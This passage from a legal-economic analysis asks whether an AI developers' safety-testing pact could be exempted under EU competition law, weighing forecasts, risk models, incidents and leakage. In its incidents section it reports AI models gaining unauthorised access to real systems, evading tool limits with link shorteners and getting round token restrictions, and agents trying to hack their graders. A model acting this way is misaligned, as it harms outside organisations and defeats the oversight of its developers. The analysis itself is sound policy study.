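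The objection would be weaker if the Commission itself applied the precautionary principle to a safety agreement, because a public authority would then be deciding how much weight to give an uncertain risk. The Commission could do this by declaring on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply, but it would still need a scientific assessment, and the developers cannot force it to act. A national court hearing a damages claim has no comparable power to choose a policy on AI risk, so the developers would have to convince it with evidence of how likely a catastrophe is and how much their agreement changes that likelihood.

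## Evidence on how large catastrophic AI risk is

To prove that their agreement reduces a risk, the three developers need evidence of how large the risk would be without it. Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, they would have to submit forecasts, models that build up a probability step by step, records of smaller incidents, and official assessments.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

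The best-known attempt to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people took part from June to October 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*, 80 were specialists in the risks concerned and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Hadshar describes a four-stage process in which participants discussed their forecasts and had an incentive to be accurate.

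The median specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups were proportionally closer on catastrophes from any cause, at 20% and 9%, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

An authority could challenge these figures on several grounds. The forecasts predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament ended. The participants were volunteers, and specialists who worry about AI may be more willing to spend months on such an exercise. Participants also received background material listing earlier estimates, which could have pulled their own estimates towards those figures. The general public's answers also depended on how the question was asked. Their median estimate of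 extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

### Why the gap between the groups matters

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were all specialists, and the 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two specialists. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, but the institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the results do not show how common either view is.

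The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. When the organisers asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within five years, the skeptics' median was 1%, about eight times their answer on existential catastrophe, and the concerned group's median rose to 32%. A court that compared forecasts without checking the definitions could easily conclude that forecasters disagreed when they had answered different questions.

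For the developers, the benefit of the agreement is proportional to the baseline risk. If the agreement removed a hundredth of the risk, it would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.12 percentage points on the tournament specialists' estimate, but by only about 0.02 percentage points on the superforecasters' estimate.

The specialists know more about AI, which might incline a court to trust them, but some of them probably chose their field because they already thought AI was dangerous. The superforecasters have a measured record of accuracy, though mostly on other subjects. Averaging the two groups' estimates would not help much, because an average is only reliable if their errors roughly cancel out, and nobody knows whether they do.

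The developers would do best to build their case on the superforecasters' 2.13%, because they could then win without persuading the court that the specialists are right. However, about half of the superforecasters gave an even lower figure.

### What a record on short questions shows

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. The tournament also included some shorter-term questions, and they did badly on one of them. According to Longterm Wiki, they gave an AI system only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

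One such miss does not prove that they are poor forecasters, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. The miss still matters for the long-term questions, since someone who underestimates how fast AI improves may also underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous. But a forecaster could be wrong about the speed of progress and still be right that governments would step in before a catastrophe.

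Even an excellent short-term record could not settle whether the risk of extinction is 3% or 0.38%. If there were 100 comparable and independent dangers, each with a 3% chance of materialising, the chance that none did would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). At 0.38% each, it would be about 68%. If none of the 100 materialised, that would therefore favour the lower estimate quite strongly. With only one danger to observe, the chance that it does not materialise is 97% under the higher estimate and 99.6% under the lower, so its not materialising would provide almost no evidence about which is right.

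A good record shows that a forecaster handles evidence carefully and knows the limits of their knowledge. That is a reason to take their long-range forecasts seriously, but it does not show that those forecasts are correct.

### The expert panel's figures for 2026

The institute now runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth survey took place between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked again about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, but this time under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers:

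| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the best current figures the developers could file, but a court would first have to decide which scenario applies. The developers could support the rapid scenario with evidence for Amodei's statement that AI systems now help build their successors.

The court would also have to choose a period over which to measure the risk. The developers' agreement delays particular models by three months, but most of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 comes from models that do not exist yet. The figures for 2030 are therefore more relevant, and they are much lower. The 1% risk by 2030 in the rapid scenario, spread evenly over the four and a half years after the survey, comes to about 0.06% for any three months.

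A median also does not show how unsure the experts are. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts across all questions, and each expert's own uncertainty for the rest. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to revise its first results after outside critics found an error in how it had framed one question, as the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records.

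The ninth survey also covered a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. On this question the superforecasters were slightly more worried than the experts, so a court would not have to choose between the two groups.

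That makes the smaller disaster attractive to the developers, but 50 deaths are far fewer than a catastrophe would cause. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems, and they also considered transport accidents. Many of these events would be unrelated to the models that the three developers hold back.

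### Models that multiply probabilities

A forecast gives the court a number without showing how the forecaster reached it. A quantitative risk model breaks a disaster into steps, estimates each one and combines the estimates, so the other side can identify which estimate it disputes. The Commission would then have to challenge a specific figure instead of calling the whole claim speculative.

The most detailed public attempt concerns cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each type they calculated

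expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor without AI, from sources such as threat reports and case studies. Experts then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain hacking test problems. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in 2025 increased the expected damage.

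The sample behind these results is small. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. One of them gave a figure three times lower than the starting value without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that value. For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues simulated five experts by giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 different instructions for each. If Anthropic were one of the three developers, the Commission would certainly object that the company's own product had produced the evidence.

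Where humans and simulated experts both made estimates, they agreed well on the chance that each step succeeds, but the humans expected more total damage, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Expected damage fell in two of the models, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting values had. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

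The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the ranges around the estimates reflect only what an expert is unsure about within the model. They leave out the possibility that the model itself is wrong, for example because it omits an important kind of attack.

A second model, published in July 2026, also accounts for how a developer releases its system. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply expected harm by a factor that is higher if anyone can download the system and lower if only approved users have access. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the starting point alone is uncertain by a factor of ten. They chose the other values, including how much more harm AI would cause, themselves for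 illustration.

Their strongest evidence is about capability. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, no model released before 2026 completed every step. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A court could have someone repeat the test. But Anterola and colleagues point out that two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, and success in a simulation is not the same as success against a real company with people defending it.

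For biological attacks, they judged the public evidence too thin to estimate the risk numerically. This is a serious gap in the developers' case, because an engineered disease is one of the more plausible ways AI could contribute to millions of deaths. The models work best for ordinary crime, where estimates can start from past losses.

### How errors compound

Suppose an expert estimates the chance that, within a year, attackers use AI to cause a power cut that kills a very large number of people:

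1. A capable group makes a serious attempt: 50%.
2. It gets into the grid operator's network: 20%.
3. Once inside, it does damage that takes weeks to repair: 10%.
4. The long power cut leads to mass deaths: 10%.

Multiplying these gives 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

If each estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which would be good accuracy for questions like these, the true chance could be anywhere from 1 in 16,000 to 1.6%, a 256-fold range. The lower figure assumes all four estimates are too high (0.25 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05), and the upper figure assumes all four are too low (1 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2).

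Independent errors partly cancel, so if each of four estimates is typically off by a factor of two, their product is typically off by a factor of about four (2 to the power of √4). But an expert who overrates AI will probably do so at every step, and then the errors compound.

The steps may also be connected. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at avoiding detection too. In the example, attackers who have got into the network are likely to be more skilled than average, so an expert who used the average attacker's chance of success for the third step would underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking experts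 to assume that the previous step had succeeded.

Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, can represent such connections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using them to help decide when cyber risk becomes intolerable. However, they need many estimates. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, can require 1,024 separate probabilities (2¹⁰), and hardly any would come from data.

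More seriously, nobody can check the final figure. An insurer can test a flood risk model against records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk models cannot be tested this way, because the catastrophes have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. Modellers can still vary each input to see which ones change the result, and build several models with different assumptions. If the result hardly changes, the court knows that it does not depend on a single doubtful guess, though the models could all share the same mistake.

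Workshop participants also suggested that many current risk models give a lower bound, since they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. This argument would help the developers, but it only works if the models' estimates for the scenarios they include are not too high.

### Incidents and near misses

Incidents that have already happened avoid some of these problems. The developers could cite several from 2026, besides the attack by OpenAI's agents that Amodei mentioned in September.

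On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation. But Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers changed one of the transcripts to make it clearer that the systems were real.

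The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise without the usual safeguards and had deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

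The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, were milder. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and did not name the organisations involved, some of which were US government agencies. A court would probably want the names, at least confidentially, before it relied on such a report.

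These incidents can prove that advanced models sometimes take harmful actions nobody asked for, and that a developer's precautions sometimes fail. They also show that a developer can overlook a problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of unauthorised access. It found a fourth, from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

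These findings cannot show how likely a catastrophe is. Even the rate of incidents varies widely between them. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, while the British test produced unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. The tests differed in what the models were asked to do and which safeguards were on, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own four cases unlikely to arise in ordinary use.

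To estimate the risk of catastrophe from incident data, the developers would also need to know how many near misses occur for each disaster. Aviation authorities can estimate such ratios because they have records of both near misses and crashes. No AI catastrophe is on record, so the developers have no similar basis for choosing between a ratio of one in a thousand and one in a billion.

The incidents may even help the Commission. Several happened because of a misconfigured test environment, which a developer can fix without its competitors' help. They also happened during testing, which the agreement would expand.

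The absence of a catastrophe so far, however, would give the Commission only weak evidence that the risk is low. Even if the risk had been 10% in each of the four years since ChatGPT appeared, the chance of no catastrophe over that period would have been about 66% (0.9⁴). The record with weaker models is also little evidence of how risky stronger ones will be.

### The International AI Safety Report

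A court that distrusts both sides' experts might turn to an official assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the science with guidance from more than 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, nominated members of its advisory panel. The writers had full control over the content, although AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were among the reviewers. The Commission's guidelines give particular weight to this kind of report.

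The developers could use this evidence to show that serious scientists consider the danger real. For example, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But being unable to rule this out reflects a lack of evidence and does not show how large the risk is.

Expert opinion varies widely on the likelihood of loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas. That judgment dates from February, before the summer's incidents, so the developers would have to update it.

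Bengio and colleagues wrote for policymakers, who they say face an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A court, unlike a policymaker, cannot respond to inconclusive evidence by taking precautions.

The developers should also avoid presenting the same evidence twice. The report draws on research by the Forecasting Research Institute for some of its scenarios and forecasts, so where it repeats the institute's figures, it does not independently confirm them.

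### Risk files under the Code of Practice

Developers may already have written their own estimates of the risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks from the most advanced models. Risk modelling means working out how a model could lead to harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code's Measure 3.3 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling methods without defining them, and experts disagree about which methods qualify.

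Two developers could therefore follow the Code conscientiously and produce files that a court cannot compare, for example if one describes scenarios in words and the other calculates probabilities. A file that meets the Code's requirements is evidence that the developer took the risk seriously, but its risk estimate could still be wrong.

A file written before the agreement has an important advantage over evidence prepared for a competition case, because the developer did not write it to win an exemption. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will probably look for contradictions between the file and the developers' defence.

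A developer's case for the exemption might well conflict with its own earlier statements. It has to show that there is a substantial risk to reduce, even though it has to argue that the risk is acceptable whenever it wants to release a model. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), for example, argued that the company's models of summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to later catastrophes. Anthropic has since adopted a policy of publishing such reports every three to six months, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for February 2026 again examines the risk of sabotage by its own models.

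The two positions can be consistent. The 2025 report leaves out disasters in which people deliberately misuse a model, and it covers one company's existing models, while the joint agreement concerns future models from three companies. A developer could believe that its current model is safe enough to sell and that the next generation will not be safe without joint tests. But it would need to explain the difference before the Commission quoted the developer's own report against it.

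### Estimates from the firms that seek the exemption

Developers have reasons both to overstate the risk and to understate it. A high estimate helps them justify the agreement and may also impress investors, because a dangerous model is presumably powerful. A low estimate helps them release products and avoid regulation. The court should therefore ask what a developer stood to gain when it made the estimate. A developer's admission that its own model broke into someone else's computer is more credible than its prediction that a catastrophe will follow unless it is allowed to coordinate with its competitors.

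Outsiders also struggle to check the developers' figures. Anterola and colleagues note that companies often measure dangerous capabilities with private tests. Participants at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues worried that developers report successes more readily than failures. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. An authority could cite this to argue that the leaders exaggerate, although the leaders may know things about unreleased models that the panel does not.

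The developers' evidence is still useful, since often no one else has it. They can make it more credible by giving outside evaluators the raw transcripts, including those from failed tests, and letting the evaluators choose which ones to examine. For the probability of catastrophe, they could ask an independent body to collect forecasts from both specialists and superforecasters, with the questions fixed in advance and every answer published. A developer's most persuasive estimate would be one it gave the AI Office before anyone proposed the agreement, when a high figure could only have made it harder for the developer to release its own model.

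## Evidence that an agreement lowers the risk

Even if a court accepts an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, the three developers still have to prove that their agreement makes one less likely. The risk reduction is

Δp = risk without the agreement − risk with the agreement.

If the agreement makes a catastrophe more likely, Δp is negative. Nobody can observe both risks, because the developers either sign the agreement or do not. They have to explain how it would lower the risk and support each step with evidence:

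1. The delay allows joint tests.
2. The tests find dangerous faults that the developers would otherwise have missed.
3. The developers repair those faults.
4. Companies outside the agreement do not cancel out the gain.

Suppose the risk without the agreement is 100 in 100,000, and the three developers' models account for 60 of that. The joint tests cover the faults behind half of the 60. Of the risk covered, 40% comes from faults that the tests catch and the developers would otherwise have missed, and repairs work half the time. The agreement would then lower the risk by 60 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6 in 100,000, before any effect on other companies. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any of them shrinks the benefit, and a value of zero eliminates it.

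### What testing and repairs can achieve

The developers can use test records and release dates to show that they spent the delay on testing. It is harder to show that three months of testing makes much difference to the risk. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of work on alignment (making models behave as intended) could greatly reduce the risk. This is his judgment rather than a measured result, and it concerns a period four to eight times as long as the three developers' delay.

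There is better evidence that outside testers find faults. In the 2025 pilot exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than it expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. But the companies had relaxed some safeguards for the tests, so ordinary users may have faced less of this problem. Both models were already on sale, so the exercise did not require anyone to delay a release.

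Also in 2025, a US government testing centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker could have combined them with another attack to control the computer the agent was using. The combined attack worked in about half of attempts. OpenAI reported that it fixed the flaws within one business day. This example supports the second and third steps, but the Commission could also use it against the agreement, because the tester was a public body, no competitors had to agree on anything, and the fix was quick.

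Outside scrutiny can help even before the outsiders start work. For example, Anthropic found its fourth case of unauthorised access while gathering transcripts for METR.

To measure whether a repair works, the developers could use what the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls a threat simulation. Testers ask novices to carry out the core steps of a simulated attack, some with access to the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates. If 10% succeed without the model, 35% with the faulty version and 15% with the repaired one, the repair has cut the model's contribution from 25 percentage points to 5.

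A good result could still mislead the court. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents that attacked outside systems in the summer of 2026 also tried to hack the program that graded their performance. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had already argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expect of them. The developers could reduce the problem by keeping some tests secret until after the repairs, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

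### What would have happened anyway

The Commission requires a causal link between the agreement and the benefit, so the developers can count only tests and repairs that would not have happened without the agreement. If the joint tests find ten serious faults and the developers' own tests would have found seven of them in time, only the other three count.

The Commission would have plenty of evidence that developers test without a joint agreement. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Some developers have published frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities they will test for and how the results affect release. The AI Act also requires some testing, and OpenAI promised, without a formal agreement, to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators.

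OpenAI's promise is weaker evidence than it looks, because a developer loses few sales by letting evaluators in but could lose many by holding back a finished model for three months if its rivals do not wait. The developers' best reply would be an internal document from before the negotiations showing that one of them shortened its tests because a competitor was about to launch. Disclosing it would be embarrassing, but it would show how competition affected testing in practice.

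The developers can hardly argue that they would have broken the law without the agreement, so they can credit it only with measures that go beyond the AI Act, such as letting competitors test their models and waiting for the results.

After a year or two, the developers could also compare models the agreement covers with models it does not. Suppose that before the agreement, users and researchers found serious faults after release in 8 of 20 models above the agreed capability level, and afterwards in 3 of 20. For models below that level, the number fell from 6 of 20 to 5 of 20. Better safety research might explain the improvement in the uncovered models, and it probably helped the covered ones as well. Subtracting it leaves

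(8 − 3) − (6 − 5) = 4 of 20 models

that the agreement may have made safer. Economists call this method difference in differences. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount, which is doubtful if the most capable models have new kinds of fault. Three developers may also release so few models above the level that chance could explain the difference. And if researchers search harder for faults once the agreement is in force, they will find more of them, and a useful agreement could look useless.

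### The claim that competition makes AI safer

An authority might argue that the agreement raises the risk because it weakens competition. In September 2026 the EU's competition chief said that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The same official also spoke about the need to regulate AI companies, and so was probably not arguing that safety should be left to the market. A senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem.

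Others at the Commission were more open to slowing down. On 16 September its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities can help them pace development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). The announcement does not commit the Commission to accepting a private agreement, but the developers could use such a meeting to ask what evidence the Commission would want.

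Companies can compete on safety if customers prefer safer products. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always tried to create such a "race to the top", and a competition authority would quote him. But he now thinks this is not enough, and that commercial incentives can also start a race to the bottom.

European AI companies mostly rejected his call for a slowdown. In a statement quoted in *Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, 2026), the French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their market position. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs warned that arbitrary thresholds would discourage open innovation near the frontier. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, wanted to accelerate, although he supported the idea of independent evaluators inside AI companies.

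These companies have an interest in the outcome, as the American ones do. Their complaint applies to some agreements more than others. If only the three leading developers wait, smaller rivals gain three months to catch up. The leaders would entrench themselves if they persuaded governments to impose the same threshold on everyone, or if they chose tests that only a large company could afford.

Kristian Kersting, a professor of AI in Darmstadt, raises an objection that is more relevant to Δp. He does not consider it genuine regulation if a few large companies decide what counts as dangerous, select the inspectors and ask for an exemption from competition law. Such companies could choose tests they expect to pass. An American antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) likewise warns of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in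 the name of safety.

### Schinkel's case against cooperation

Economic research on sustainability agreements gives this suspicion a theoretical basis. In *Response to the public consultation of the "draft revised Horizontal Guidelines"*, the Amsterdam economist Schinkel (2022) told the Commission that competitors are likely to do even less for sustainability if they are allowed to coordinate their efforts.

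Some customers will pay more for a greener product, so each firm invests to win them from its rivals. If the firms agree on a common standard, none of them has to fear a greener rival, and they all save money by setting the standard low. The same could happen with safety. Suppose two developers can each take €15 million in profit from the other by spending €10 million on extra safety work. When they compete, both spend the money, their gains cancel out, and each ends up €10 million worse off than if neither had spent anything. If they are allowed to coordinate, they will agree not to spend it.

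Schinkel reports that this result also holds with many firms, with customers who would pay little or nothing extra, and with managers who care about sustainability for its own sake. Agreements that fix only prices or quantities do tend to increase sustainability. But firms enter these agreements voluntarily only if consumers are left worse off and the firms' extra profits could not compensate those consumers, so the agreements would fail the exemption's second condition.

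He also doubts that leaving members free to exceed the agreed standard, or monitoring them, is much of a safeguard. He argues that members agree on a standard precisely so that nobody will exceed it, and that monitoring can make matters worse by helping the group notice a member that offers something better. AI developers usually present monitoring as proof that they are serious, so they would need to show that their monitors look for models that fall short of the standard and do not discourage developers from exceeding it.

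An exception in the model is that cooperation can increase effort when each firm's investment benefits its competitors so much (through what economists call spillovers), and the firm itself so little, that no firm wants to invest first. Schinkel found it difficult to think of even mildly convincing examples of this in sustainability.

Suppose extra safety tests cost each of three developers €10 million. A developer that runs them alone wins €2 million from customers who value safety. Its tests also make a catastrophe less likely, which saves each developer an expected €6 million, because a catastrophe caused by any of them would lead to lost trust and strict new laws for all three. The developer would gain €8 million by spending €10 million, so it does not run the tests. If all three run them, the gains from customers cancel out, but each developer saves an expected 3 × €6 million = €18 million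 and is €8 million better off after the cost of its tests.

Whether Schinkel's warning applies to the three developers therefore depends on which assumptions fit their market:

- **Customers can see and reward the effort.** This is plausible for faults that affect the buyer, such as leaked data or wrong answers. It is much less plausible for catastrophic risk, which a customer can hardly judge and cannot escape by choosing a safer supplier.
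- **A firm keeps most of the benefit of its own effort.** For catastrophic harm this is probably false, since a disaster would hurt the careful developers along with the careless one. Shared test results also help rivals directly.
- **Firms agree on the standard that suits them best.** This probably holds for AI developers too. They would take account of what a disaster would cost all of them, but not of the far larger losses to everyone else.

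The developers can use economics to argue that competition might produce too little testing, but that argument does not justify trusting whatever standard they choose. The Commission can compare the standard with what each developer required before the agreement. If one developer used to require 12 tests before release and the agreement requires 8, the agreement may have lowered safety, even if the other two developers used to require only 5.

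Schinkel thinks firms that rely on the exception should have to support it with concrete evidence. For the AI developers, that means showing that one of them previously lost customers because it decided to wait, or that one developer's safety work helped its rivals. Nobody has measured whether competition raises or lowers catastrophic AI risk overall, so a general statement from either side should carry little weight.

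### Leakage to other developers

Even a strict standard can fail if the risk moves elsewhere. In climate policy, this is called leakage, as when a country taxes emissions and factories move to one that does not. Customers who cannot buy the three developers' newest models may buy from a company that runs fewer tests, and that company can use the extra revenue to catch up. The European reaction suggests that other companies would not wait. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called the debate irrelevant for European firms because they first had to close the technological gap.

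In the earlier example, testing and repairs removed 6 in 100,000 of the risk. The other 40 in 100,000 came from companies outside the agreement. The result depends on how much the delay increases their share:

| Increase in outsiders' risk | Added risk per 100,000 | Δp per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 |
| 15% | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | −2 |

A modest amount of leakage can therefore wipe out the benefit, particularly if outsiders already account for much of the risk.

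How far the outsiders lag behind matters most. If their best models are six months behind, the three developers can delay for three months and still be the first to sell a model with a given dangerous capability. If an outsider is only one month behind, it will sell an equally capable, possibly untested model two months before they do. The developers could have an evaluator run the joint tests on outsiders' public models, which would show how capable those models are and whether they have the same faults. Sales figures from the delay period would show how many customers switched. A business that switches its email assistant adds little risk, so the developers should look separately at customers who use models for hacking or biology.

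The agreement could also do harm in ways other than leakage. Developers that rely on the same tests may all miss a fault that three separate sets of tests might have caught. A delay also keeps companies from using the new models to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. If attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, the three-month delay holds back only defenders. Developers who left out these effects would report only the part of Δp that favours them.

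### Outside evaluators

The developers cannot prove everything when they sign, but they can arrange to collect evidence afterwards. The outside evaluators Amodei proposes would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how companies train their models. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Constantin, Anthropic's version gives them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

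Such evaluators could confirm the first three steps of the developers' argument. They could see when a test took place, whether the developer already knew about the fault and whether the repair worked, but not what happens at companies outside the agreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of the evidence a court might receive. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

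A court should not simply adopt conclusions whose evidence it cannot examine. But if competing developers published all their evidence, they could use the details of one another's research to coordinate more than their safety work. They could solve both problems by giving the full report to the Commission or the court in confidence, and only an edited version to one another.

### Agreed measures of capability

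The agreement also needs a way to measure which models are capable enough to be held back. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss. Loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

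Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss figures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage where models learn to solve problems and write code. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but also scored lower, at 137 against 149.

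A developer can also change its loss figure by adjusting how it trains or evaluates a model. Worse, a limit on loss could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The agreement could then raise catastrophic risk (a negative Δp) even if every developer complied.

Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. An evaluator would have to test every developer's models on the same material to set a common threshold. Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

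Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic expects these figures to change if laboratories coordinate. If all three developers recorded their own figures before signing the agreement, a court could compare them with later ones. Better oversight of agents would be some evidence of lower risk. Slower research would show only that the agreement restricts competition, unless the developers could connect the slowdown to a specific danger.

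### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date obliges the developers to check whether the agreement still works, and an expiry clause ends it unless they renew it. Both limit how long a useless restriction can last, though neither proves a benefit. They also help because, under the Commission's rule, the exemption applies only while the agreement meets all four conditions.

When they sign the agreement, the developers should decide what a review will look at. They might agree that the delay ends if the joint tests find no serious fault that a developer's own tests had missed. If joint tests find such a fault in 30% of models on average, they have a 17% chance of finding none in the first five models (0.7⁵) and a 3% chance of finding none in the first ten (0.7¹⁰). A review after five models could therefore end a useful agreement, while a review after ten might come years too late for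 consumers if the agreement is useless. One compromise is to shorten the delay after five models without such a fault and end it after ten.

The review should also use the repair records. If testing takes four weeks on average and repairs take two, the developers cannot justify a three-month delay and should cut it to six weeks. Leakage can turn the benefit negative between reviews, so the agreement could suspend the delay automatically as soon as a company outside it sells an equally capable model without comparable tests.

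## Measuring the benefit by willingness to pay

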